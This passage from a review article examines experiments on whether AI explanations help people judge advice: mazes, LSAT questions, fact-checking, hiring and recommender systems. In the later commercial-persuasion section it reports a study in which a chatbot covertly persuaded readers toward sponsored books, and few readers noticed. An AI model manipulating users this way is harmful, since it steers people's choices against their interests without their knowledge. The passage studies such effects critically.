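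The evidence of harm is somewhat better in people's own descriptions of the three styles, which a language model graded for correctness. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046).

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their main example is an AI that judges whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit and, if its answer is yes, draws the path. A person who sees the drawing can check whether the line crosses a wall, instead of having to solve the maze, trust the AI or ignore it. People could then be more accurate than either they or the AI would be alone, even if the AI was usually worse than they were, because they would only have to solve the mazes it got wrong.

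They compare this with NP-complete problems, whose solutions can take an extremely long time to find but are quick to check. The comparison also shows a limit of the method. If the line crosses a wall, the AI's path is wrong, but another path may exist. And if the AI's answer is that there is no path, it has no line to draw.

A small change to the question can make the same drawing almost useless. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI names the one with the shortest route. A line to that exit shows that the route exists but doesn't show that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld suggest solving this by drawing the shortest routes to all three exits. That would help, but a person would still have to trust that the AI had not missed a shorter route to one of them.

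The format of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to its value. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle a factual question, but one from a book review may be glowing even though the review is negative overall.

For most tasks in this research, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation can prove the answer. At best it can expose a flaw in how the AI reached the answer. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely helps. An AI often has a plausible reason for a wrong answer, so people see no flaw. It can also have a bad reason for a right answer, and people who spot the flaw may then reject good advice, as some of those who saw wrong explanations of architecture may have done.

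They also reviewed earlier experiments covering 29 tasks. They credit explanations with helping people do better than either people or the AI alone in only five tasks, and in all five the explanations let people check the answer. This evidence is weaker because they already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. A better test would be to vary how easy checking is and observe what people do.

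### The cost of checking a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran such a test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They propose that people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from getting it right. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They argue that earlier experiments missed this because the explanations used in them saved people little work. For example, reading an argument about a law school question takes about as much effort as answering the question.

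In the experiments, people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was the path to the exit it recommended, and whenever the recommendation was wrong, that path went through a wall. People got feedback during practice but not during the test.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Effect on acceptance of wrong advice |
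|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, and whether people saw a highlighted path | The path reduced it in hard mazes, but not detectably in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions | Lower with the highlighted path, in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the AI's mistake was | Zero when the path changed colour after crossing a wall |
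| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Lower with the larger bonus |

The easy mazes in the first study were 10 squares wide, the medium ones 25 and the hard ones 50. In hard mazes, the highlighted path also made people more accurate overall. If the researchers' estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, the path cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a hard maze by a factor of nearly six, with a plausible range from about 2.4 to 16.

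This is strong evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but there is less evidence that the reduction grows with difficulty. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted an effect in medium mazes but did not find a clear one, and they report no test of whether the effect differed between maze sizes. The lack of an effect in easy mazes is also hard to interpret. All the testers had solved every easy maze without help, so people seldom accepted wrong advice about these mazes even without an explanation, and there was little overreliance to reduce.

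In the second study, the written explanation listed directions such as "left, left, up, right". It contained the same path, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted wrong advice about as often with these directions as with no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the directions therefore did not act as a signal to trust the AI, although the competence-cue account predicts that they would. However, the researchers recruited the people who saw written directions separately, after the first study, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

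The third study tested whether some overreliance would remain no matter how obvious the mistake was. In one version the path stopped at the wall, and in another it turned blue after crossing the wall. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw it, and each faced about three wrong recommendations. A real AI would be unlikely to offer this explanation, because a program that could detect that its path crossed a wall would not recommend that exit.

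The fourth study tested the benefit side of the theory by varying the bonus. If the AI is wrong about a fifth of the mazes, catching every mistake is worth an average of 10 cents per maze with the larger bonus, but only 0.2 cents with the smaller one. People accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger, and the highlighted path again reduced overreliance. In a fifth study, 76 participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations of harder mazes.

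The maze experiments show that people will check an answer if they have an easy way to do it. But the researchers guaranteed that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. This is nearly the opposite of Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which used polished LSAT arguments.

### Visual puzzles and law school questions

Later experiments with the same kind of law school questions had a more encouraging result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of help on two tasks. It is the current version of the paper mentioned earlier as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

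The first task was a visual puzzle in which people chose which of eight panels completes a pattern. In a preliminary study, 27 people were 37.0% accurate on their own, 49.8% accurate after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% accurate after then seeing an explanation. The explanation significantly increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

In the main experiments, each kind of help went to 20 people, who each solved ten problems. The AI was right on six and wrong on four.

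| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreement when right | Recovery when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by a person | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
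| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The figures are consistent with the accuracy identity. For example, language-model explanations on the LSAT give 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%. The same formula gives the 57.0% for explanations of the puzzles.

On the puzzles, people who read explanations corrected 13 of 80 AI mistakes, compared with 30 of 80 for those who saw probabilities. However, correction rates did not differ significantly across the four kinds of AI help (p = 0.055). The two groups' answers also came from different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers with explanations, and a specialised puzzle-solving program produced those with probabilities. Cohen and colleagues chose each group's puzzles to include the intended number of AI mistakes, and the mistakes shown to one group may have been easier to spot.

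Total accuracy was similar in the two groups because the probabilities also led people to reject more right answers. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the puzzle-solving program had decided whenever its top option led the second by more than ten percentage points, and people had decided the rest. Recovery would have fallen to 31.2%, but accuracy would have been 69.5% because nearly all the right answers would have been kept.

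On the LSAT, the language model's explanations made people more likely both to agree with the AI's right answers and to recover from its wrong ones, a pattern that persuasion alone cannot produce. People who saw these explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to outperform the AI, which was right 60% of the time.

The evidence on recovery alone is less certain. Cohen and colleagues report a highly significant difference, but their test statistic is identical to the one they give for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. A simple comparison of the 38 mistakes people corrected with explanations and the 22 they corrected without them gives a p-value of about 0.01. That value is somewhat too low, because the comparison treats four answers from the same person as independent.

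Higher recovery also does not prove that people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, because each question had four options. After wrong advice, people answered incorrectly 72.5% of the time without explanations and 52.5% of the time with them. Some of that improvement could have come from people who would otherwise have rejected the AI's answer and then picked another wrong one.

The explanations may have helped in this way because of their content. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for one or two sentences about every option, describing what it meant and how it related to the question. People who saw all four had something much closer to a comparison of the options than to an argument for one answer. The human-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment were less helpful, and their author had not written them to help people compare the options.

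An earlier version of the paper gave another reason for the contrast between the tasks. People have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle into shapes and positions before they can use it, whereas an explanation of an LSAT question is already in the same form as the question. Similarly, in the maze experiments, a highlighted path helped but written directions did not. The earlier version also noted that the language model gave its LSAT answers very high probabilities whether or not they were right, which would explain why showing the probabilities did not help on that task.

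The general conclusion changed more than the results did. The earlier version described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without making them more accurate, and sometimes make them less accurate. The current version concludes that no single kind of help works best for every task. This is a better summary because the results differ so much between the two tasks, although 20 people per group is too few to say which features of the tasks matter.

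### Checking against documents and CVs

In many jobs, people can check an AI's explanation against its source material. *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment mentioned in the last section, gave 208 people this opportunity. Each person assessed eight claims, and the AI's advice was wrong for half of them. For each claim, they could use the AI's verdict or decide that the claim needed more research, and they could open two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

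One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation of the verdict quoted a document that said a windmill on a good site could generate that much within three years. A reader could open the document and find the passage.

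People used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with explanations of the verdict, 32.1% with explanations of uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. These differences were not significant, but explanations of the verdict could plausibly have raised the use of wrong verdicts by as much as 12 percentage points.

People did read less when they saw explanations. Without them, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those shown explanations of the verdict and 55% of those shown explanations of uncertainty. People apparently treated the explanations as a partial substitute for the documents, with no detectable loss of judgement. *Show me the evidence* suggests that access to the documents helped people assess the AI critically. This is plausible, but everyone had access, so the experiment cannot show how much difference it made.

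Explanations did harm in a hiring experiment even though participants could read the applicants' CVs. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, asked 218 people to rate the suitability of six job applicants. Participants saw an AI's score for each applicant. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw an explanation for each score.

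People were more likely to report that a score had violated their expectations when it was inaccurate, and they moved their own ratings further away from inaccurate scores than from accurate ones. But people who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not. Hunsicker and colleagues had hoped that explanations would make such mistakes more noticeable by pointing people to the parts of the CV that the AI had misjudged. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference.

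One possible reason is that readers can check only part of an explanation against a CV. They can confirm that an applicant has three years of experience, but the CV does not show how much those years should count. An explanation can therefore state every fact in the CV correctly and still support a score that is far too low.

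## Persuasion and better choices as goals of recommender explanations

A recommender system suggests films, books or products that a person might like, often with a reason, such as that people with similar tastes enjoyed them. By 2005, researchers in this field had noticed that a reason can make an item more attractive without helping people judge whether they will enjoy it. They began to measure the two effects separately, but later research on AI advice has often treated more trust or acceptance as a sign that explanations work.

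### Seven aims

Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims that an explanation can serve:

| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Reveal how the system arrives at its recommendations |
| Scrutability | Give users a way to correct the system |
| Trust | Make users more confident in the system |
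| Effectiveness | Lead users to better choices |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to try an item or buy it |
| Efficiency | Speed up users' decisions |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

The goals of recommender explanations can conflict. Telling someone that a film is a funny comedy may help them decide whether to watch it, but it doesn't explain how the system picked it. And people who learn how a system works may trust it less.

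Persuasiveness is how much an explanation makes a person want or choose the recommended item. Researchers can measure it as soon as the person has read the explanation. Decision effectiveness is how much the explanation helps a person choose items they will like, so researchers can measure it properly only after the person has tried the item. An explanation that puts someone off a film they would have hated is effective but not persuasive. Persuasiveness corresponds to acceptance of factual advice, and effectiveness corresponds to appropriate reliance on it.

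Researchers have often confused persuading users with helping them make better choices. Tintarev and Masthoff describe a study of restaurant recommendations that counted how often users found the first suggestion acceptable. Other studies asked people whether an explanation would help them judge an item they had not yet tried. Neither approach measures whether people made good choices.

### Willingness to watch a film

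Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, ran the best-known early test of how persuasive explanations are. The test used MovieLens, a website that predicts how much a user will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. They asked 78 users to imagine having a free evening and enough money for a cinema ticket. The users saw 21 film recommendations, each with a different kind of explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to see each film.

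| Explanation | Average willingness to watch |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of similar users' ratings, grouped into good, neutral and bad | 5.25 |
| How often the system's past predictions had been right | 5.19 |
| Bar chart of similar users' ratings, ungrouped | 5.09 |
| The film stars a favourite actor or actress | 4.92 |
| None | About 4.5 |
| Average rating among all users | 3.94 |

The best chart raised willingness by about 0.7 points, and the overall average rating lowered it by about 0.6. The statement about past predictions did almost as well as the best chart, although it contained nothing about the film. Similarly, Lai and Tan later found that a sentence about the AI's accuracy worked as well as highlighted words in hotel reviews.

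The situation was imaginary and nobody watched the films afterward, so the ranking shows only which explanations were most persuasive. Herlocker and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped users choose films they enjoyed, but that experiment was inconclusive.

### Rating a book twice

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, found a way to measure both effects on the same item. A person rates a book from its explanation alone, without seeing the title or author, then examines the book and rates it again. The gap is

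gap = rating from the explanation − rating after examining the item.

A positive average gap means the explanation oversold the books, and a negative one means it undersold them. An average near zero is not enough to show that an explanation is effective, because overselling some books can cancel out underselling others. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also calculated the correlation between the two ratings, which is high when people give their highest first ratings to the books they later rate highest.

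Suppose a reader sees five books with two styles of explanation, a chart of other readers' ratings and a short description of the plot.

| Book | Rating from chart | Rating from description | Later rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The chart gets much higher first ratings than the description. But its average gap is +1.4 and its correlation with the later ratings is zero, so it taught the reader nothing about which books to choose. The description has an average gap of zero and a correlation of 0.95. If a third style had led the reader to rate the books 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, its average gap would also be zero, but the reader would have ranked the books exactly backwards.

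In the real experiment, 34 people, mostly students, rated books on a five-point scale. Each recommended book came with three explanations, shown separately. One was the type of chart that had done best in the MovieLens study. Another listed words from the book's description that matched the reader's tastes, and the third listed the reader's earlier ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. After examining the books, people gave them an average rating of 3.75.

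| Explanation | Average first rating | Average gap | Correlation with later rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of similar readers' ratings | 4.49 | +0.74 | −0.02 |
| Matching keywords | 3.75 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Influential earlier ratings | 3.75 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The most persuasive explanation was therefore the least useful. Such charts might oversell a book because a system that recommends books similar readers liked will nearly always have a favourable chart to show, whether or not this reader will like the book.

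The other two styles were only modestly effective. A correlation of 0.34 means people's first ratings accounted for about 12% of the variation in their later ones. To approximate reading a book, Bilgic and Mooney also had people look at its Amazon page, including the reviews.

### Explanations that people like

If people prefer the explanations that help them most, a company could improve its explanations just by asking users which ones they like. Two later studies used the two-rating method to test whether people do prefer them, and got different results.

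*Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds* (Gedikli, Ge and Jannach, 2011) compared keywords with tag clouds, which show the labels users have attached to a film, with the more common labels in larger type. A personalised version also coloured the labels to show which ones the person would probably like or dislike. Nineteen people rated recommended films from each display without seeing the titles, then read about the films and rated them again.

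| Display | How much people liked it (0.5–5) | Average gap | Correlation | Average time to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1.87 | −0.46 | 0.54 | 31 seconds |
| Tag cloud | 3.74 | −0.13 | 0.79 | 14 seconds |
| Personalised tag cloud | 3.87 | −0.08 | 0.83 | 11 seconds |

Here the displays that people liked were also more effective. With keywords, people underrated films by almost half a point on average, whereas the average gap for books had been zero. However, the gaps had a standard deviation of about one point for all three displays, so even with a tag cloud a person could easily misjudge a film by a full point.

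Tintarev and Masthoff found a conflict instead. In one of their four experiments, 47 people each rated four cameras on a seven-point scale, read Amazon reviews and rated the cameras again. One group saw a chart of customer ratings, another saw each camera's price, brand and type, and a third saw the three features they had said mattered most to them. In another experiment, 48 people watched up to three short films. The explanation for each film gave its status in a top-50 list, its genre and a randomly chosen feature, or its genre and the feature most important to the viewer, such as the actors.

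The gaps below ignore direction, so overselling and underselling cannot cancel out.

| Items | Explanation | How much people liked it (1–7) | Average size of gap | No opinion of the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Chart | 2.83 | 1.77 | 23.9% |
| Cameras | Same features for everyone | 2.38 | 1.14 | 16.7% |
| Cameras | Personalised features | 3.27 | 1.88 | 1.6% |
| Short films | Top-50 status | 2.55 | 1.09 | 28.9% |
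| Short films | Genre and random feature | 3.51 | 1.78 | 7.0% |
| Short films | Genre and personalised feature | 3.21 | 1.69 | 11.4% |

For cameras, people liked the personalised explanations significantly more than the standard ones, but those who read them predicted their later opinions significantly less well. Nearly everyone who saw a personalised explanation felt able to judge the camera, so these explanations seem to have helped people form opinions without making them accurate. Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that personal details encourage stronger expectations. Someone who reads that a film stars their favourite actor may expect to love it, then find that the actor has only a minor role.

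They conclude that personalisation was clearly detrimental to effectiveness in most cases. That is too strong, because only the camera experiment found a significant disadvantage compared with the unpersonalised features. Two earlier film experiments also found a disadvantage, but it could easily be due to chance, and for the short films the personalised explanations did slightly better.

The good score for top-50 status is also misleading. People who saw this explanation declined to rate the film more than a quarter of the time, and many others gave it the middle rating. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that a middle rating can never be far wrong. In the invented example, a reader who knew nothing and rated every book 3 would have an average gap of 1.2 points, ignoring direction, compared with 1.8 for the reader who trusted the chart. An uninformative explanation can therefore score better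 than a misleading one, and may even appear effective.

People who saw the camera chart underrated the cameras by 0.77 points on average, even though the reviews were overwhelmingly favourable. Several distrusted charts with few reviews or no negative ones, and one objected that not everybody could possibly have liked the camera.

### When the correct answer is a later preference

Researchers who test factual advice usually know the correct answers in advance, such as which hotel reviews are fake. When a system recommends a film, the correct answer is the person's own opinion after watching it, which does not yet exist when they read the explanation.

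The explanation could therefore change the viewer's answer. Someone who has read that the ending is brilliant might enjoy it more or be more disappointed. If they enjoy it more, the gap would be small partly because the explanation shaped the experience. Researchers could check for this by having some people try the item without an explanation. The short-film experiment had no such group, but average ratings after viewing were similar for all three explanations (4.8, 4.6 and 4.9 out of 7), so there is no obvious sign that one kind made the films more enjoyable than another.

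A bigger concern is that most of these experiments gave participants more information about an item instead of letting them experience it. Tintarev and Masthoff's participants, for example, read camera reviews, 88% of which were favourable. An explanation that oversold a camera could look accurate if the reviews oversold it too.

Mistakes also differ in size and consequences. A person can overrate a film by one point or by four, whereas a verdict on a hotel review is either right or wrong. In earlier research, Tintarev and Masthoff found that people considered overselling less helpful than underselling, especially for expensive items. Underselling is harder to notice in ordinary use, because people who reject a film seldom find out that they would have loved it.

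Many recent experiments collect ratings only before people try the recommended item. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) tested generated film explanations on 759 people, measuring persuasiveness, satisfaction and intention to watch. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews and reversed the meaning of some of them. The 278 participants generally changed their opinions and buying intentions in the direction of the summary, and negative summaries had the larger effect. Both studies show influence, but participants did not watch the films or use the products.

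### What sellers gain from persuasion

A company that sells books earns money when people accept its recommendations, whether or not they enjoy the books. Gedikli and colleagues note that overselling may help a firm promote a new product, but customers who feel cheated may abandon the system. They consider mild underselling safer. Persuasion can also serve a public purpose, as in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), but the explanations' success still depends on what people choose, not how much they like it afterwards.

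Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how strongly a chatbot could influence real choices. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive from a large catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were not systematically better or better suited to the reader.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one |
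|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that also tried to persuade readers | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% |

The two chatbots without labels or concealment had the same interface and put sponsored books in the same position. The 34-percentage-point difference between them therefore came from the instruction to persuade. The labels had no significant effect.

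After choosing, readers could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had created real interest in the books. The offer is a useful check against people agreeing just to finish the task, but readers decided before they had read the book. Whatever persuaded them to choose it could also have persuaded them to keep it, so the test is closer to a second measure of persuasiveness than to a measure of effectiveness.

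The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion group, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Some of those who gave up their book may have realised that it did not suit them, while others may have resented the manipulation.

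*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on later satisfaction. It reports randomised experiments with millions of an online retailer's customers and products. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%, compared with no live help. AI-generated product descriptions raised them by 2–3%. Return rates and customer ratings did not get worse, as they might have if the AI had mainly persuaded people to buy things they didn't want.

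However, these averages include purchases people would have made anyway. If customers return 5% of ordinary purchases but 10% of the extra ones that better descriptions produce, a 3% rise in sales increases the overall return rate only from 5.0% to about 5.1%. People may also keep a disappointing item because returning it is too much trouble. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of better information from that of more persuasive text. Three of the five researchers worked for the retailer or advised it.

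### Choosing explanations by clicks or sales

Companies often show different versions of a page to randomly chosen customers and keep the version that sells more. Suppose a bookshop tests the two styles from the invented example this way, and the reader buys every book with a first rating of at least 4. The reader buys all five books with the chart and two with the description, so the shop adopts the chart.

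The reader would have been better off with the description, which leads to only the two best books, with an average later rating of 4.5. The chart leads to the same two books and three others that the reader rates 3, 2 and 1. Even if the reader returned the two worst, the shop would have sold three books instead of two. The shop would have a reason to prefer the description only if disappointed readers bought less in future, which a short test would not detect.

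The damage can spread if the system treats purchases as evidence of taste. It then counts every book this reader bought because the chart oversold it as one the reader wanted, and becomes more likely to recommend that book to similar readers.

Satisfaction surveys may not reveal the problem. In the e-book experiment, readers who used any of the chatbots were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search engine, but no more confident that their book was a good fit. Complaints are also an unreliable warning, because only 22.3% of readers noticed any bias when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and 14.6% when it hid its intent. A company that chose explanations based on sales and satisfaction surveys could therefore select the persuasive chatbot without intending to mislead anyone.

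## Is accepting explained advice a bias or a reasonable inference?

People can reason well and still accept wrong advice because of its explanation. A good explanation may be evidence that the advice is right, and people who follow good evidence will sometimes be wrong. Whether their overreliance is a bias, meaning a systematic error of judgement, depends on how much evidence the explanation gave them and what they could have known about it.

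### The case for calling it a bias

If an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by similar amounts, it makes people more willing to agree without making them better at telling the two apart. Schoeffer and colleagues mention that some researchers describe this with signal detection theory, the study of how people distinguish a signal from noise. A smoke alarm with a lower threshold goes off in more fires, but also for more burnt toast. On the bias view, explanations lower people's threshold for agreeing without changing their ability to detect errors. Random highlights fit this view well because they raised agreement with the hotel-review AI despite containing no evidence about any review.

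Some psychologists also think that people believe what they read by default. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then signalled whether each was true or false. People distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. If belief comes first and doubt takes effort, every extra sentence in favour of an answer should make that answer harder to reject.

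Sperber and colleagues doubt this interpretation because participants could infer nothing useful from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so they had no reason to put effort into processing the signal. Automatic acceptance disappeared in similar experiments with statements such as "Patrick is a good father", which have obvious implications if they are false. Belief by default therefore only weakly supports the bias view, at least when people care about the answer.

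### When a plausible explanation is evidence

The best reply to the bias view is that wrong answers are often harder to defend than right ones. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and its explanation looks plausible in 80% of the cases where it is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is right when its explanation looks plausible is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.56 / 0.74, or about 76%.

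If the explanation looks implausible, the chance is 0.14 / 0.26, or about 54%.

Now suppose a person is right 72% of the time alone. They should ignore unexplained advice, which is right only 70% of the time, but adopt advice with a plausible explanation. Out of 100 cases, they then get 56 right by adopting the AI's answer and about 18.7 of the other 26 right by using their own judgement. Their accuracy rises from 72% to about 74.7%, but they also adopt 60% of the AI's wrong answers, up from none without explanations.

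The table compares this person with someone who adopts the same number of answers but ignores whether the explanations are plausible. The agreement figures are for two-option questions, where people sometimes reach the AI's answer on their own.

| Measure | Ignores the advice | Adopts plausibly explained advice | Adopts 74% of advice at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of right advice | 0% | 80% | 74% |
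| Adoption of wrong advice | 0% | 60% | 74% |
| Agreement with right advice | 72% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Agreement with wrong advice | 28% | 71.2% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 74.7% | 70.5% |

An experiment that recorded only final answers could make the reasonable person look badly biased. Their agreement with wrong advice more than doubles, and the gap between their agreement with right and wrong advice shrinks from 44 points to 23. The original gap came entirely from their own knowledge, which they now use in only about a quarter of cases. A researcher would need to know their first answers to see that they respond sensibly to explanations. Where they disagreed with the AI, they would switch to 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

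The explanations do not have to be very informative to be worth following. If plausible explanations accompanied 80% of right answers, the person would still gain by following them as long as they accompanied no more than about 72.6% of wrong ones.

However, the calculation assumes that the person is equally accurate whether or not the AI's explanation looks plausible, and that seeing the advice does not affect their own judgement. The agreement figures also assume that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. But easy cases might produce both plausible explanations and correct human answers. If the person is right on 78% of the cases with plausible explanations and about 55% of the others, their accuracy without the AI is still 72%, but adopting its advice whenever the explanation looks plausible lowers their accuracy to about 70%.

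The example also treats all mistakes as equally serious. When the person disagrees with the AI on a two-option question and its explanation looks plausible, the AI is right about 55% of the time. Following the AI is then the worse choice if accepting wrong advice is more than about 1.21 times as bad as rejecting right advice. The same explanation could therefore justify accepting the AI's verdict on a hotel review but not its advice to send a patient home.

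### When every recommendation has a good explanation

If the AI's explanations look plausible equally often for right and wrong answers, a plausible explanation is no evidence that a particular answer is right. Whether 80% or 100% of the explanations look plausible, plausibly explained advice is still right 70% of the time, so the person in the example should ignore it. Adopting every recommendation would lower their accuracy from 72% to 70%.

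Explanations could still be a sign that an AI is good overall. If AIs that give explanations tend to be more accurate, it makes sense to trust them more, which is a reasonable version of the competence-cue account. In a randomised experiment, this inference leads to a false conclusion, because people get advice of the same quality with or without explanations. But participants usually can't know that another group is seeing the same recommendations without explanations.

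Guo and colleagues object more generally to treating explanations as evidence. They argue that an explanation cannot change the choice of a perfectly rational person who has already seen the case and the recommendation, because that person has already made full use of the information it repackages. A worked solution similarly adds no information to an equation, but most people still find it useful because they can't see every consequence of the information they have. The objection also fails if an explanation adds outside facts, for example if a language model's explanation includes the fact that a particular car engine is known to fail early.

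### Judging by outcome or by strategy

Fok and Weld distinguish two standards for appropriate reliance. The outcome-graded standard, the usual definition, depends on whether the advice turns out to be right. Under the strategy-graded standard, people should accept advice when they can expect the AI to do better than they would. In the Bayesian example, the person adopts wrong advice in 18 of every 100 cases. These 18 cases are mistakes under the outcome-graded standard but not under the strategy-graded one.

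Fok and Weld prefer the second standard. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment failed. They also imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under the outcome standard it was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. In another example, an unsure person who is usually 60% accurate defers to an AI that is 99.999% accurate, which seems sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

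How well people should expect an AI to perform depends on the information they use. Its past performance alone may justify always deferring to it, but then the team cannot do better than the AI. Experienced photographers get better results by generally using a camera's automatic exposure but overriding it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. People can also learn that certain recommendations are more reliable, such as positive results from an AI that rarely gives false positives. Fok and Weld doubt that explanations improve these judgments much unless they help people verify the AI's answer.

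The Bayesian example suggests that this condition is a little too strict. The person can't verify anything, yet scores 74.7%, higher than either the person alone (72%) or the AI alone (70%). Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, so they might count a weak clue as a small amount of verification. Their warning that an AI often has credible reasons for wrong answers is a stronger objection to the example, because the advantage disappears as more wrong answers come with plausible explanations.

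The strategy standard also has a problem, because it is unclear whose expectation should count. If the person's own expectation counts, almost any acceptance is reasonable for someone who thinks highly enough of the AI. If the researcher's counts, a person can fail the standard for not knowing something nobody told them.

Guo and colleagues use a form of the strategy standard by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker. They also weigh each mistake by its expected loss in accuracy, because following an AI slightly less reliable than oneself is a smaller error than following one that is much less reliable. By this measure, a person who is 72% accurate can lose no more than two percentage points on average by always copying an AI that is 70% accurate.

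However, their benchmark still uses some hindsight. Their main method assumes the ideal decision-maker already knew the results observed in the experiment. When every case is different, this amounts to knowing which answer is right. Some of the loss they attribute to following the AI on the wrong law school questions may therefore have been unavoidable. They report that their conclusions also held with a more conservative method.

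### What participants need to know

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if participants had enough information to identify the best response. For example, someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast gives a high chance of rain has not decided badly if it stays dry. Researchers should compare the choice with the best one given the forecast, and tell participants beforehand how they will score it.

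For this, participants need to know what answers they can give, what outcomes are possible and how much each combination is worth. They also need the probability of each outcome or enough information to estimate it.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021 and found that their standard applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only seven gave participants enough information in every condition. Another three did so in some conditions, for a total of 10 (26%). For four more, the published descriptions were too incomplete to tell. Only seven of the 39 clearly used the same rule to pay participants and to evaluate their answers.

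They illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment on overreliance. 500 people each look at 20 flights and decide which to book. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents for every delayed flight they book and every punctual one they turn down. An AI predicts whether each flight will be late, and participants know that it is right 80% of the time. They see a number described only as "the model's confidence in its prediction". Those who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

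Hullman and colleagues object that nobody told participants how often flights were late, which can greatly affect how often a predicted delay is correct. Suppose the AI correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, its predictions of a delay are right 80% of the time. If only a tenth are late, they are right 31% of the time. The confidence score would solve this problem if it gave the probability that each prediction was right, but participants could not tell from the description whether it did.

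Even when participants have all the information, they can do badly for different reasons. Hullman and colleagues list four sources of loss, which would look like this for someone who follows wrong advice:

- The person starts with too high an estimate of the AI's accuracy.
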